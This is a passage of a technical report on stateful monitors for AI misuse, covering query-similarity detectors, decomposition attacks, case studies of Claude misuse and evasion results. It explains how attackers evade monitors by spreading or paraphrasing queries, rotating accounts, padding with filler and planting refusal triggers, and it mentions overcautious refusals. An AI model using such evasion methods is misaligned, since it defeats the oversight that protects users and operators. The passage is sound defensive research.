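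An attacker who can trigger real alarms in someone else's session doesn't need access to the store. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can exploit a safety filter's false positives to block legitimate users. On Hacking the Cloud, Frichette describes a testing feature of Claude, since deprecated, in which a fixed string triggered a refusal. An outsider could plant the string in material an innocent user's agent would read, and the agent would keep refusing until someone reset its context. Starting a new session fixes this unless the monitor keeps its record by account.

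Keeping a record for each sender or site avoids the problem, but the monitor may not know where the text came from. In that case, it could restrict that session and leave the user's record unchanged. A user could exploit this by hiding hostile text in his own document and posing as a victim.

Old records can cause similar harm without any attacker. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, security researchers complained that Claude rejected even simple follow-up messages once it had judged something earlier in the conversation to be a violation. They had to start a new session. Starting a new session might not help if a monitor remembers across sessions.

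Suppose a monitor adds up each user's suspicion scores and raises an alarm when the total reaches 3. A security engineer who has one ambiguous session a week, scored at 0.3, sets off the alarm in week ten. If each score instead halves every four weeks, her total levels off at about 1.9. An attacker who scores 0.6 a week would still reach 3 in week ten. But an attacker who keeps his weekly score to 0.3 gets the same total as the engineer, so the monitor can't flag him without also flagging her.

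Adding up scores also treats the engineer's sessions as independent evidence. If her job explains all of them, ten sessions are hardly more suspicious than one. A reviewer who learns what her job is should be able to clear them all at once, which requires the store to link each score to its session.

Wrongful refusals can rise as a monitor's memory grows, even when nobody has tampered with the memory. Choi and colleagues let their guard learn from 12 streams of attacks that were new to it. Its overall accuracy clearly improved on 11 of them, but wrongful refusals also rose on 11. On the stream where it had done worst, missed attacks fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

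### What the monitor should tell the agent

The monitor could allow or block each action without revealing anything about its records to the agent. The agent's context then stays free of history, and a probing user learns no more than he would from any other refusal. But without a reason for the block, the agent may try the same action again or give up on a harmless task.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has its monitor send the agent an explanation instead. Cursor reports that the agent can often continue in a narrower, safer way, and that only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption for the user. Explanations are riskier when the monitor remembers earlier sessions. An explanation could quote hostile text from an old session and bring back what the reset had removed. A user who can read the explanation may also learn which rule to avoid next time.

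As a middle course, the monitor could give the agent a risk level from a fixed list, such as low, medium or high. An attacker can't insert an instruction into one of three words, and a cautious agent could respond to "high" by asking for confirmation before it sends anything. But the agent has to take the warning seriously, and the agents in the experiments by Leong and by Xu and colleagues mostly ignored labels on stored text. A warning about a sender might work better, though those results are a reason to test it first. If the agent becomes visibly more careful, a probing user can also roughly estimate his own score, and the security engineer would get worse service without knowing why.

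The monitor could also restrict the agent's tools, for example by blocking email to outside addresses for the rest of the episode. Software enforces the restriction even if hostile text has altered the model's behaviour, which is why the strictest defence in *Trojan Hippo* stopped every attack. Such a block also makes legitimate tasks fail. A narrower rule, such as requiring approval for recipients the company has never written to, would block fewer of them.

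Leong's test without the recall tool failed because GPT-5.1 could get the same rule from the document collection, so it is safer for a monitor to block the final harmful action than one of several routes to it. How a restriction appears to the agent may also matter. When Leong left the recall tool in place but made it return nothing, neither of the two models tested searched for the rule elsewhere in any of 295 runs.

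The best default for the company's email agent seems to be a restriction on outside recipients, with a short, fixed message that names the blocked action. The restriction doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and the message adds almost nothing to the context. Someone still has to approve exceptions. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions eventually triggers a request for the user's permission. That works well against an outsider, because the employee knows whether she meant to send the payroll file. If the employee is the attacker, the request has to go to an administrator.

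## Detecting probing by the similarity of queries

Premise 3 is that a monitor can recognise that separate attempts belong together. When no login connects them, the monitor has to compare their contents. Researchers first developed this method for image classifiers, where an attacker's queries tend to look alike. The reason for that similarity only partly applies to language.

### Why a search leaves near-copies

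An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier return the wrong label. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier has to find the alteration by trial and error. He sends slightly different versions of one picture, uses the answers to estimate which changes bring him closer to a wrong label, makes a small change of that kind, and repeats.

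An attacker's queries stay close together because he learns little about small changes from large ones, and because the finished picture still has to look like the original. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) measured this for several attacks and found that consecutive queries were, on average, between 20 and 380 times closer to each other than random pairs of ordinary photographs. A successful attack usually took hundreds to tens of thousands of queries.

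A detector that uses this has five parts. The feature extractor turns each query into a short description, such as a list of numbers, that stays nearly the same when the query changes slightly. The query store holds the descriptions of past queries. A similarity measure compares each new description with the stored ones, and a threshold sets how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match. The last part is the action that follows a match, such as rejecting the query or closing the account.

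### A separate store for each account

The detector that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019 keeps a separate store for each account. They built it for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes.

Their feature extractor is a neural network, called an encoder, that reduces each picture to 256 numbers. Comparing the pixels directly would have been simpler. But a slight rotation changes a large share of a picture's pixels, and the service would have had to keep a full copy of everything its customers sent. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of pictures. Let *a* and *a′* be the encodings of a picture and an altered version of it, and let *b* and *c* be the encodings of two different pictures. Training minimises

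‖*a* − *a′*‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*b* − *c*‖²),

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance and *m* is a fixed margin. The first term pulls versions of the same picture together. The second pushes different pictures apart, and becomes zero once they are at least *m* apart.

When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 nearest past queries from the same account and averages their distances to the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query. To set the threshold, Chen and colleagues imagined customers sending all the training pictures in random order, and chose the value at which the detector would flag 0.1% of the pictures. This false-positive rate is per query and assumes that harmless customers send unrelated pictures.

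As a simplified example of the calculation, suppose the encoder reduces each picture to a single number, the detector uses three neighbours instead of 50, and the threshold is 1.

| Sender | Stored queries | New query | Three smallest distances | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 2, 9, 15, 31 | 20 | 5, 11, 11 | 9 | Allowed |
| The same customer, repeating a picture | 2, 9, 15, 20, 31 | 20 | 0, 5, 11 | 5.3 | Allowed |
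| Attacker | 40.0, 40.2, 40.3, 40.7 | 40.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | Flagged |

A detector that used only the nearest neighbour would have flagged the repeated picture. Using several neighbours also lets the defender set a higher threshold for the same false-positive rate, which forces attackers to spread their queries further apart. But a detector that uses 50 neighbours can't flag anything before an account's 51st query.

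Chen and colleagues then ran two existing attacks without modifying them. Both always succeeded in the end. One took 14,720 queries on average and set off the detector 288 times. The other took 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, the highest rate this detector can reach, because it empties the account's store after each detection.

They counted detections because the attacker loses an account with each one. He can continue the attack from a new account, using what he has already learned, but he may need another phone number or credit card to open it. Someone who has to open 288 accounts to get one mislabelled picture may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

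Attackers can try to reduce the number of accounts they need by disguising their queries. Chen and colleagues tested several disguises, including changes in brightness and a neural network trained to redraw each picture without changing its label. With the redrawn pictures, one attack succeeded 76% of the time and used 97 accounts. When the researchers replaced the encoder with pixel distance, the same attack used only 12 accounts, so most of the protection came from the encoder's learned features.

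The number of accounts also depends on how many queries an attack needs. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six attacks against this detector and needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average. Some of their attackers had an easier task because any wrong label counted as success or because they could also see the classifier's confidence. Still, having to get 21 phone numbers would deter far fewer people than having to get 288.

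### One store for everybody

Blacklight assumes that attackers can get new accounts almost for free. It therefore stores all customers' queries together, so that an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts.

A shared store soon becomes very large, and comparing each new picture with millions of old ones would take too long. Blacklight speeds this up with fingerprints:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that most tiny alterations disappear.
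2. It takes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for larger pictures) and computes a hash from each. A hash is a number that comes out the same for identical runs and completely different for runs that differ at all.
3. It sorts the hashes and keeps the first 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It looks for a stored fingerprint that has more than 25 of these 50 hashes. If it finds one, it rejects the query.

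A small alteration changes only the hashes of the runs it touches, so two versions of a picture still share most of their hashes. Blacklight can look up matching hashes in a table, and in tests the lookup time hardly grew with the size of the store. It also mixes a secret random value into each hash so that an attacker can't calculate the fingerprints.

Li, Shan and colleagues chose to reject queries rather than ban accounts because a ban does little against someone with many accounts, and a wrongful ban harms an honest customer much more than one wrongly rejected query. But rejection works only if the detector catches nearly all of an attacker's queries, since the attacker can learn from every one that gets through. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight caught 69% of the queries in one slow-moving attack and at least 96% in the other four, and none of the five succeeded within 100,000 queries. The detector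 by Chen and colleagues caught less than 2%, and attackers who kept going succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time.

That comparison is a little unfair to the older detector, which can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%, because it empties its store after each detection. That rate is enough if every flag closes an account and accounts are expensive, but it's useless for blocking individual queries. For the company's email agent, rejecting individual queries is the better choice, because the outsider has no account to close and closing the employee's would punish the victim.

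The published version, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022), extended the tests to eight attacks. The system detected all of them, often after only a few queries.

Both designs eventually delete stored queries, so an attacker can also wait. If Blacklight's store were emptied once a day, an attacker who stopped at every rejection and continued after the next reset would need 1,092 resets, or about three years, with the fastest attack in the 2020 tests. Chen and colleagues calculated that if their detector kept queries for 100 hours, the attack with redrawn pictures, which they considered the most effective, would take over a year to complete undetected. These delays would shrink in proportion if someone found an attack that set off the detector less often.

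### Detection against false alarms

In any of these detectors, the threshold that catches attackers also catches some harmless queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, stated the problem formally. Let *H*(*x*) be the features of a query *x*, let *δ* be the random change an attacker adds to it, and let *τ* be the threshold. Then

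detection rate = P(‖*H*(*x* + *δ*) − *H*(*x*)‖ ≤ *τ*),

false-positive rate = P(‖*H*(*x*₁) − *H*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *τ*),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two unrelated harmless queries. Raising *τ* can only increase both probabilities, and lowering it can only reduce both.

Their simplest model shows how much an attacker gains by spreading out his queries. Each harmless query is a number close to its own whole number: one near 7, another near 8, and so on. The detector rounds every query to the nearest whole number and flags it if the result matches an earlier one. A harmless query can cause a false alarm if it strays more than half a unit from its own whole number. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation *β*. In one dimension, Hooda and colleagues' bound is

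detection rate ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/*β*)) × (1 − false-positive rate),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The factor 2(1 − Φ(0.5/*β*)) is the chance that the noise moves a query by more than half a unit. The table gives the highest detection rate the bound allows.

| Attacker's spread *β* | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
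| 0.5 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.9% | 44.5% |

In this model, accepting ten times as many false alarms helps the defender very little, while spreading out queries helps the attacker a great deal. Real detectors may not match these numbers, because their designers can adjust the threshold and the features together. Hooda and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector that computes hashes differently. When queries were more spread out, keeping the same detection rate meant more false alarms.

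A more general version of the bound covers any feature extractor that roughly preserves distances. This version also depends on how far apart harmless queries usually are. If they are close together, the defender has to set a low distance threshold to avoid flagging them, and then misses more attacks. This matters for agents because their harmless requests are often nearly identical.

Spreading out test queries also makes the attack harder, because the further they are from the picture the attacker is working on, the worse his estimate of which change to make next. In the experiments, estimates from widely spread queries led to smaller increases in the classifier's error. So a detector that an attacker can evade may still help the defender, if evading it slows the attacker down enough.

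### Attackers who adapt, and the detectors built in reply

The detectors of the time didn't slow attackers down enough. Feng and colleagues raised the success rate of attacks on four such detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues, from near 0% to near 100% on several datasets.

Feng and colleagues loosened Blacklight's threshold so that it also flagged queries that were less alike. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In earlier tests by its designers, Blacklight had held up against attackers who disguised their queries. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that reliably measuring the trade-off between robustness and accuracy requires an attacker who properly adapts to the defence.

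Several groups have since built detectors that are harder to evade. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that analyzes a whole series of queries instead of looking for a single close match. It links each new query to the most similar earlier ones, building up a graph. An attack shows up as a cluster of test queries around one picture, then a step to a new picture and another cluster, while harmless queries form scattered links. A statistical test dismisses most of the harmless groups, and a neural network examines the shape of the rest. The adaptive attack from 2023 succeeded 4% of the time against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The detector's false-positive rate was 0.04%.

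Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, improved the feature extractor instead. They started from CLIP, a large model that relates pictures to text, and trained part of it on pictures altered to confuse it, so that it would still place versions of the same picture close together. The resulting detector caught seven attacks more than 99% of the time within five queries, and they report that it also withstood three kinds of adaptive attack.

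When the detector finds a match, it can also return the stored answer to the earlier query, so the attacker learns nothing new. An honest customer who sends two similar photographs would usually still get the right label. But this wouldn't work for an email agent, because two employees may ask for a summary of "the latest message from the bank" in the same words, and one would receive a summary of the other's mail.

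A security camera that sends a picture every second produces hundreds of nearly identical queries without attacking anything. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), the most recent reply, adds a second test for such harmless near-copies. Its detector first collects a series of at least 15 similar queries, then checks how the classifier's confidence in its original label changes over the series. The confidence goes up and down more or less at random for the camera, but tends to drift for an attacker, who chooses each query based on earlier answers. The detector flags the series only if a standard statistical test finds such a trend.

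They compared this with Blacklight on 400 series of 50 photographs each. The table shows how many of each hundred the detectors flagged.

| Series | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Stills from a camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

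Using similarity alone, Blacklight could not catch the attacks without also flagging the cameras. In this experiment, adding the trend test solved that problem.

The evidence that these detectors stop adaptive attackers is weaker. None of the adaptive attacks that Lee and colleagues ran against their detector succeeded within 50,000 queries. But the same attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time with the corresponding attacks. This suggests that the newer test was easier to pass. The designers of all three detectors also ran their own tests, and the adaptive attack they all used is older than the detectors. Blacklight had a similarly good record until somebody attacked it in a new way.

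A trend test also can't distinguish an attacker from an honest person trying to get past a mistaken refusal. The developer who rephrases his request for a password-checking script thirty times also bases each version on the last refusal. If a monitor scored his requests, the scores might well drift down, as an attacker's would.

### From pictures to language

Some attacks on language models, like attacks on classifiers, produce near-identical queries. Examples include Best-of-N jailbreaking and the 63 attacks built on a single template in the Gray Swan competition. A detector that compares text could catch many of these attempts. Li, Shan and colleagues showed in 2022 that Blacklight can be extended to text classification.

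But an attacker who has to avoid such a detector has much more freedom with words than with pixels. An adversarial picture has to stay close to a particular original, whereas a request for the payroll file only has to produce the payroll file. Consider these two:

- "Please send this month's payroll spreadsheet to our new accountant at the address below."
- "The auditors are missing the staff salary figures. Could you let them have a copy today?"

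These queries share only a few common words. A detector that looks for matching runs of text would miss the connection, although a person would spot it at once.

Harmless requests to agents cause the opposite problem, because many are similar enough to be flagged. Suppose the company's standing instructions are 3,000 words long and an employee's request is 40 words. If the detector compares everything the model reads, any two requests will share at least 98% of their text, and the detector would flag every employee. Leaving out the standing instructions helps, but many requests would still match. Employees ask for a summary of the morning's email every day, scheduled jobs send identical text each time, and an agent that hits an error may repeat its last step.

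An encoder that captures meaning would place the two payroll requests close together, but it would also place them close to an accountant's honest question about the same file, because all three are about payroll. If the honest question is as close to the attacks as the attacks are to each other, the defender can't fix this by adjusting the threshold. This is an example of Hooda and colleagues' general result that when harmless queries are similar to one another, it is hard to set a threshold that catches attackers without also flagging other users.

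The monitor could also compare the actions the agent attempts, rather than the requests it receives. An outsider can keep rewording an email, but to get the payroll file, he still needs the agent to open the file and send it to an outside address. Attempted actions may therefore vary less than the requests behind them. But the payroll department also sends this file to an outside accountant every month, so the monitor would need information about which recipients are normal. This comparison would also miss attempts that failed before the agent did anything.

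### Matching intent instead of wording

When an attacker uses decomposition, requests that serve the same purpose may cover different topics. Someone planning to burn down a house for the insurance money might ask about ageing wiring, overloaded circuits and the heat in electrical cables. An ordinary encoder may place these questions far apart, and an electrician could ask any of them.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tried to train an encoder to recognize that such questions can belong together. Their system assumes that logins can't be trusted, so it keeps all requests in one store and uses only their text, not accounts, addresses or session numbers. Two separate encoders each turn a request into a list of numbers. The first is an existing encoder, left unchanged, that captures what the text literally says. They trained the second to capture what the request might be for.

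They trained the second encoder on harmful goals that language models had split into pieces. Pieces of the same goal should end up close together, even if their topics differ. Let *z*ᵢ be the encoding of one piece and *z*ₚ the encoding of another piece of the same goal. For each such pair, training minimises

−log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / *T*) ],

where *z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ measures similarity, *T* is a constant and the sum runs over all the other requests in the training batch. The fraction grows when the two pieces move closer to each other and further from everything else.

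Training pushes the pieces of a harmful goal away from harmless requests but never pulls harmless requests towards one another. Sun, Li and colleagues call this asymmetric contrastive learning. When they tried a symmetric version that also grouped harmless requests by purpose, performance collapsed. They also included each harmful goal in its undivided form during training. Questions about wiring and about cables may have no obvious connection to each other, but both relate to a plan to start a fire, so the full goal gives them a common point to move towards. Leaving out the full goals made the detector substantially worse.

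Once in use, TwinGate handles each request in two steps:

1. It looks for an earlier request with almost the same literal meaning. If the similarity is above a first threshold, the new request gets the same verdict as the old one.
2. Otherwise, it looks for an earlier request with a similar purpose. If that similarity is above a second threshold, it blocks the new request. If not, the request goes through.

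It then stores both encodings and the verdict. In the second step, a match counts even if the earlier request went through, because each piece of a split task looks harmless and the first one normally gets through.

The first step handles the repetitive requests of honest users. If TwinGate allowed a request for an email summary yesterday, it will allow the same request today without checking whether the two share a purpose. But if it wrongly blocks a common request once, it will block the same request from everyone who sends it afterwards, at least until somebody corrects the record or it leaves the store. Sun, Li and colleagues had removed duplicates from their data, so their tests couldn't measure how much the first step helps with repeated requests. Even so, the detector did clearly worse without that step.

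The TwinGate dataset contained 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful goals, and the goals used for testing were kept out of the training set. TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful goals while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that followed a fixed window of recent requests could reach similar recall, but it wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. If the company's 400 employees each made 20 requests per day, a rate of 0.2% would mean about 16 wrongful blocks daily. That may be tolerable if employees can get past a wrongful block quickly.

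"Caught" here means that TwinGate blocked at least one piece of the task. In a test with one version of each attack, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker already had one or two answers. Requiring three matches instead of one before blocking reduced recall from 77% to 51% and delayed the first block to request 4.11. Chen and colleagues could wait for 50 similar queries because an image attack needs thousands, but a monitor can't wait that long when the attacker needs only a handful of answers.

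Sun, Li and colleagues also tested TwinGate against an automated attacker that splits up tasks and tries again when a piece fails. TwinGate cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%, and more attempts didn't noticeably help. TwinGate stored the failed attempts, which made later pieces of the same task easier to recognise. When another language model paraphrased every piece, the success rate rose to 16%. An attacker that used a copy of TwinGate's trained encoder to make its requests less similar to the stored ones succeeded 18% of the time.

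These are good results for a detector that uses only text, and the paraphrasing test addresses the main weakness of matching by wording. But they come from TwinGate's own designers, and the data consisted of questions and instructions to language models, without the emails, tool calls and long contexts that agents handle. The training also relied on lists of known harmful goals. An attacker whose goal is unlike any on those lists might be harder to catch, although TwinGate did only slightly worse on attacks from a splitting model that wasn't used in its training.

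An attacker could also plant requests in a shared store to make other users' harmless requests look suspicious. Sun, Li and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had full knowledge of the system and of the exact harmless requests that users would send next. Wrongful blocks stayed at about 0.2%, however many requests the attacker planted. The text the attacker had to add to get a request blocked also made that request too different from the harmless original for the two to match.

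How long such a store can keep requests depends on traffic. One graphics processor with 40 GB of memory held six million requests without slowing down. That is about two years of traffic for the company, which gets 8,000 requests a day, but only 100 minutes for a provider that receives 1,000 a second. TwinGate can save space by merging similar old entries, and it worked almost as well when the store held a quarter as many entries as there were requests, even with the pieces of each attack spread as far apart as possible. But a provider of that size would still need about 650 million entries to cover a month, which would fill more than 100 such processors for each of TwinGate's two sets of encodings. Larger databases exist, but keeping track of an attacker who tries once a week would take far less storage for the company than for the provider.

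## Combining evidence across sessions and accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an attack in which each request looked legitimate. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The group's software split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate Claude agents. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing.

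A single session has no memory of the others, but the attackers' software tracked the progress of each intrusion and combined results from many sessions. This let the group stop and later resume without reconstructing anything. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at several operations per second.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, and says it could do so because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it worked out the operation's full extent and banned accounts as it identified them. As Brown and colleagues point out in their 2025 study of covert misuse, Anthropic didn't specify how the group had divided its work among accounts. The case therefore supports combining evidence across sessions, but it doesn't test any particular monitor. It also shows the danger of combining the evidence late, because by then the group had already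 broken into some of its targets.

Weak signals can add up quickly. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the odds that the sender is an attacker from 1:10,000 to 3:10,000, which is too low to justify action. Eight of them multiply the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, which raises the probability to about 40%. But the multiplication is valid only if all eight requests came from the same actor, and if an innocent explanation for one of them doesn't also explain the others.

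### What linked the accounts in later campaigns

In 2026, Anthropic published two reports on campaigns run through large numbers of accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic had not permitted it.

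One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which an honest customer might also ask. It was suspicious because tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. To work out who was responsible, Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, as if one program were dividing the work among them.

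Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists five.

| Operation | Accounts | What they had in common |
|---|---|---|
| False news for rural Bangladesh | 29, used in rotation by one person | A program that requested fixed batches of headlines, stories and image descriptions |
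| Distillation by Zhipu | 273 in ten days | One pipeline for extracting and cleaning Claude's reasoning |
| Distillation by Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | A fixed instruction added to each request |
| Monitoring of Chinese dissidents | Two groups of accounts | Shared infrastructure |
| Influence campaign tied to an Iranian opposition group | Number not given; at least four people | The same agent platform and the same playbook |

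The people in the Iranian case shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. A monitor that relied on network addresses and payment cards would have had little evidence connecting them, but comparing the accounts' activity could have revealed the link. By contrast, Alibaba's accounts used home internet connections and disposable email addresses to hide their origin, but every request carried the same added text.

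Sometimes the content of conversations doesn't reveal misuse even when a monitor combines many of them. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic reports that no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. An investigator could recognise the fraud only by knowing how the studio advertised the apps.

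An account can also combine the activity of several people. Anthropic investigated one account over a grant application for research on pox viruses, and it turned out to belong to a reseller whose customers, more than a dozen and unrelated to each other, were using it. A record kept for that account would have combined all their requests, so the virologist's requests could have made the other customers look suspicious. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

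Stolen credentials cause a related problem. A hacker who attacked European political parties used stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. He rotated between keys so that his requests blended in with the legitimate owners' requests. Any suspicion would then fall on the owners, much as the planted emails in the company's mailbox would cast suspicion on the employee who received them.

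Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against an attacker with thousands. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse, and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. If so, judging how sophisticated each request is may be a poor way for a monitor to identify high-risk attackers.

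These reports show that accounts run by one actor often leave traces that an investigator can connect. We can't tell from them how often, since Anthropic can describe only the campaigns it found and doesn't say how many innocent accounts mistakenly looked connected. Some leads also came from outside Anthropic, such as the OpenAI tip that started the investigation of a political campaign in Kenya. We need experiments to learn how well a monitor can connect accounts automatically.

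### Keeping one user's most suspicious requests

The simplest automatic method links requests by account. Brown and colleagues give the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked a language model for cover letters and answers to interview questions. The model helped because each request was ordinary. A monitor with access to all of an applicant's requests would have had more evidence.

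The experiments used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse and small models answer wrongly. The simulated attacker had a small model split each question into harmless-looking pieces, sent the pieces to a stronger model, and had the small model work out the answer from the replies. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1% of the time when asked directly, mainly because it refused. Splitting the questions raised this to 45%, or 51% with a small model trained to split them better. The best of the four jailbreaks reached 19%.

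The pieces were also harder to detect than the jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measured this with AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC therefore doesn't depend on which threshold the defender chooses. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless request. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless requests score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.

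Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on pieces of harmful questions that had been split up. After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 0.89 and 0.76. Even after this training, it scored a harmless request as more likely to be harmful than a piece of a harmful question about a quarter of the time.

An obvious next step is to show the judge each user's recent requests together. The judge is a language model that can read only a limited amount at once, and Brown and colleagues assumed it had room for the last 30 requests. This rolling window worked when a large share of the user's requests were harmful. But an attacker can send harmless requests between the pieces of an attack until the earlier pieces drop out of the window, so the judge again evaluates each piece by itself. Software can write these harmless requests at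 little cost.

Brown and colleagues' buffer instead keeps the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores from the user's whole history, so harmless filler mostly stays out. To push out a piece of the attack, the attacker has to send a request that scores higher, which makes the buffer as a whole more suspicious. The method depends on the pieces scoring slightly higher on average than ordinary requests, even if none scores high enough to be blocked.

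They tested this on simulated users who each made 10 to 400 requests. The trained version of Llama Guard scored the individual requests, and a judge then read the buffer, starting with the most suspicious request, and classified the user. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama-3-70B, the larger model, was worse at judging single requests but better at finding a pattern across 30 requests. The two figures in each pair aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures how well the judge ranks requests and the second measures how well it ranks users.

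Although the buffer's AUC was 0.86, between 81% and 87% of its alarms were false when Brown and colleagues set it to catch 90% of attacks. They label these figures false-positive rates, but each equals exactly one minus the precision (the share of alarms that are right), so they appear to give the share of alarms that are wrong. The buffer's advantage was that this share hardly changed as the attacker added filler. With one harmful request in 4,000, practically every alarm from the single-request classifier was false, compared with 83% for the buffer.

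With that many false alarms, a company couldn't reasonably use the buffer to lock people out automatically, though it might use it to choose accounts for a person to review. A newer judge would probably do better, since both judges tested are Llama 3 models from 2024.

Long histories could also be a problem. An employee who makes 20 requests a day reaches 3,000 in 150 working days. If 1% of her honest requests score higher than a typical piece of an attack, they fill all 30 places and push out any pieces of a real attack. The simulated users never made enough requests to test this. Letting old scores fade would make room, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait.

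The buffer also starts empty with every new account. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts costs an attacker money, may require proof of identity and can look unusual. These obstacles may deter one person working alone, but the pools of thousands of accounts that Anthropic found in 2026 suggest that they don't deter an organisation.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 therefore ignores who sent a request and groups requests by content. It handles each one in five steps:

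1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its context, and gives it a suspicion score.
2. An encoder turns the same text into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests. If one is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
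4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious requests, without exact duplicates and sorted by score.
5. In a few cases, a second language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and allows or refuses it.

The last step happens if the request is suspicious in itself, though not enough for an outright refusal, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence. A cluster has enough evidence when at least *k* requests have scored above a set minimum and its *k* highest scores add up to more than a set total.

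Suppose the company sets *k* at 5, the total at 1.8 and the minimum at 0.3. An outsider tries to get the payroll file by sending differently worded emails to different employees, and each email scores 0.4. The payroll department's own messages land in the same cluster but score 0.1. After the outsider's fourth email, the five highest scores are four of 0.4 and one of 0.1, which add up to 1.7, too low to trigger a review. The fifth email raises the total to 2.0 and triggers one. More payroll messages scoring 0.1 wouldn't change the result, because only the five highest scores count.

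Brown and colleagues instruct the second model to allow requests that merely mention security flaws, and to treat a pattern across several sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one. The excerpts it reads have session labels but no user names. This suits a monitor that doesn't rely on logins, but it could count against the developer who keeps rephrasing his request for a password-checking script, because if he opens a new session each time, his attempts might look like the work of several people.

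Clusters keep the cost manageable. Let *M* be the number of clusters and *d* the length of an embedding. The cost of handling one request is

*T* = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*,

where O(…) describes how a cost grows. The first term is the ordinary monitor, which costs the same however much traffic there is. The second covers comparing the embedding with every cluster centre and sorting the results. *C* is the cost of calling the second language model, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to it and 0 if not.

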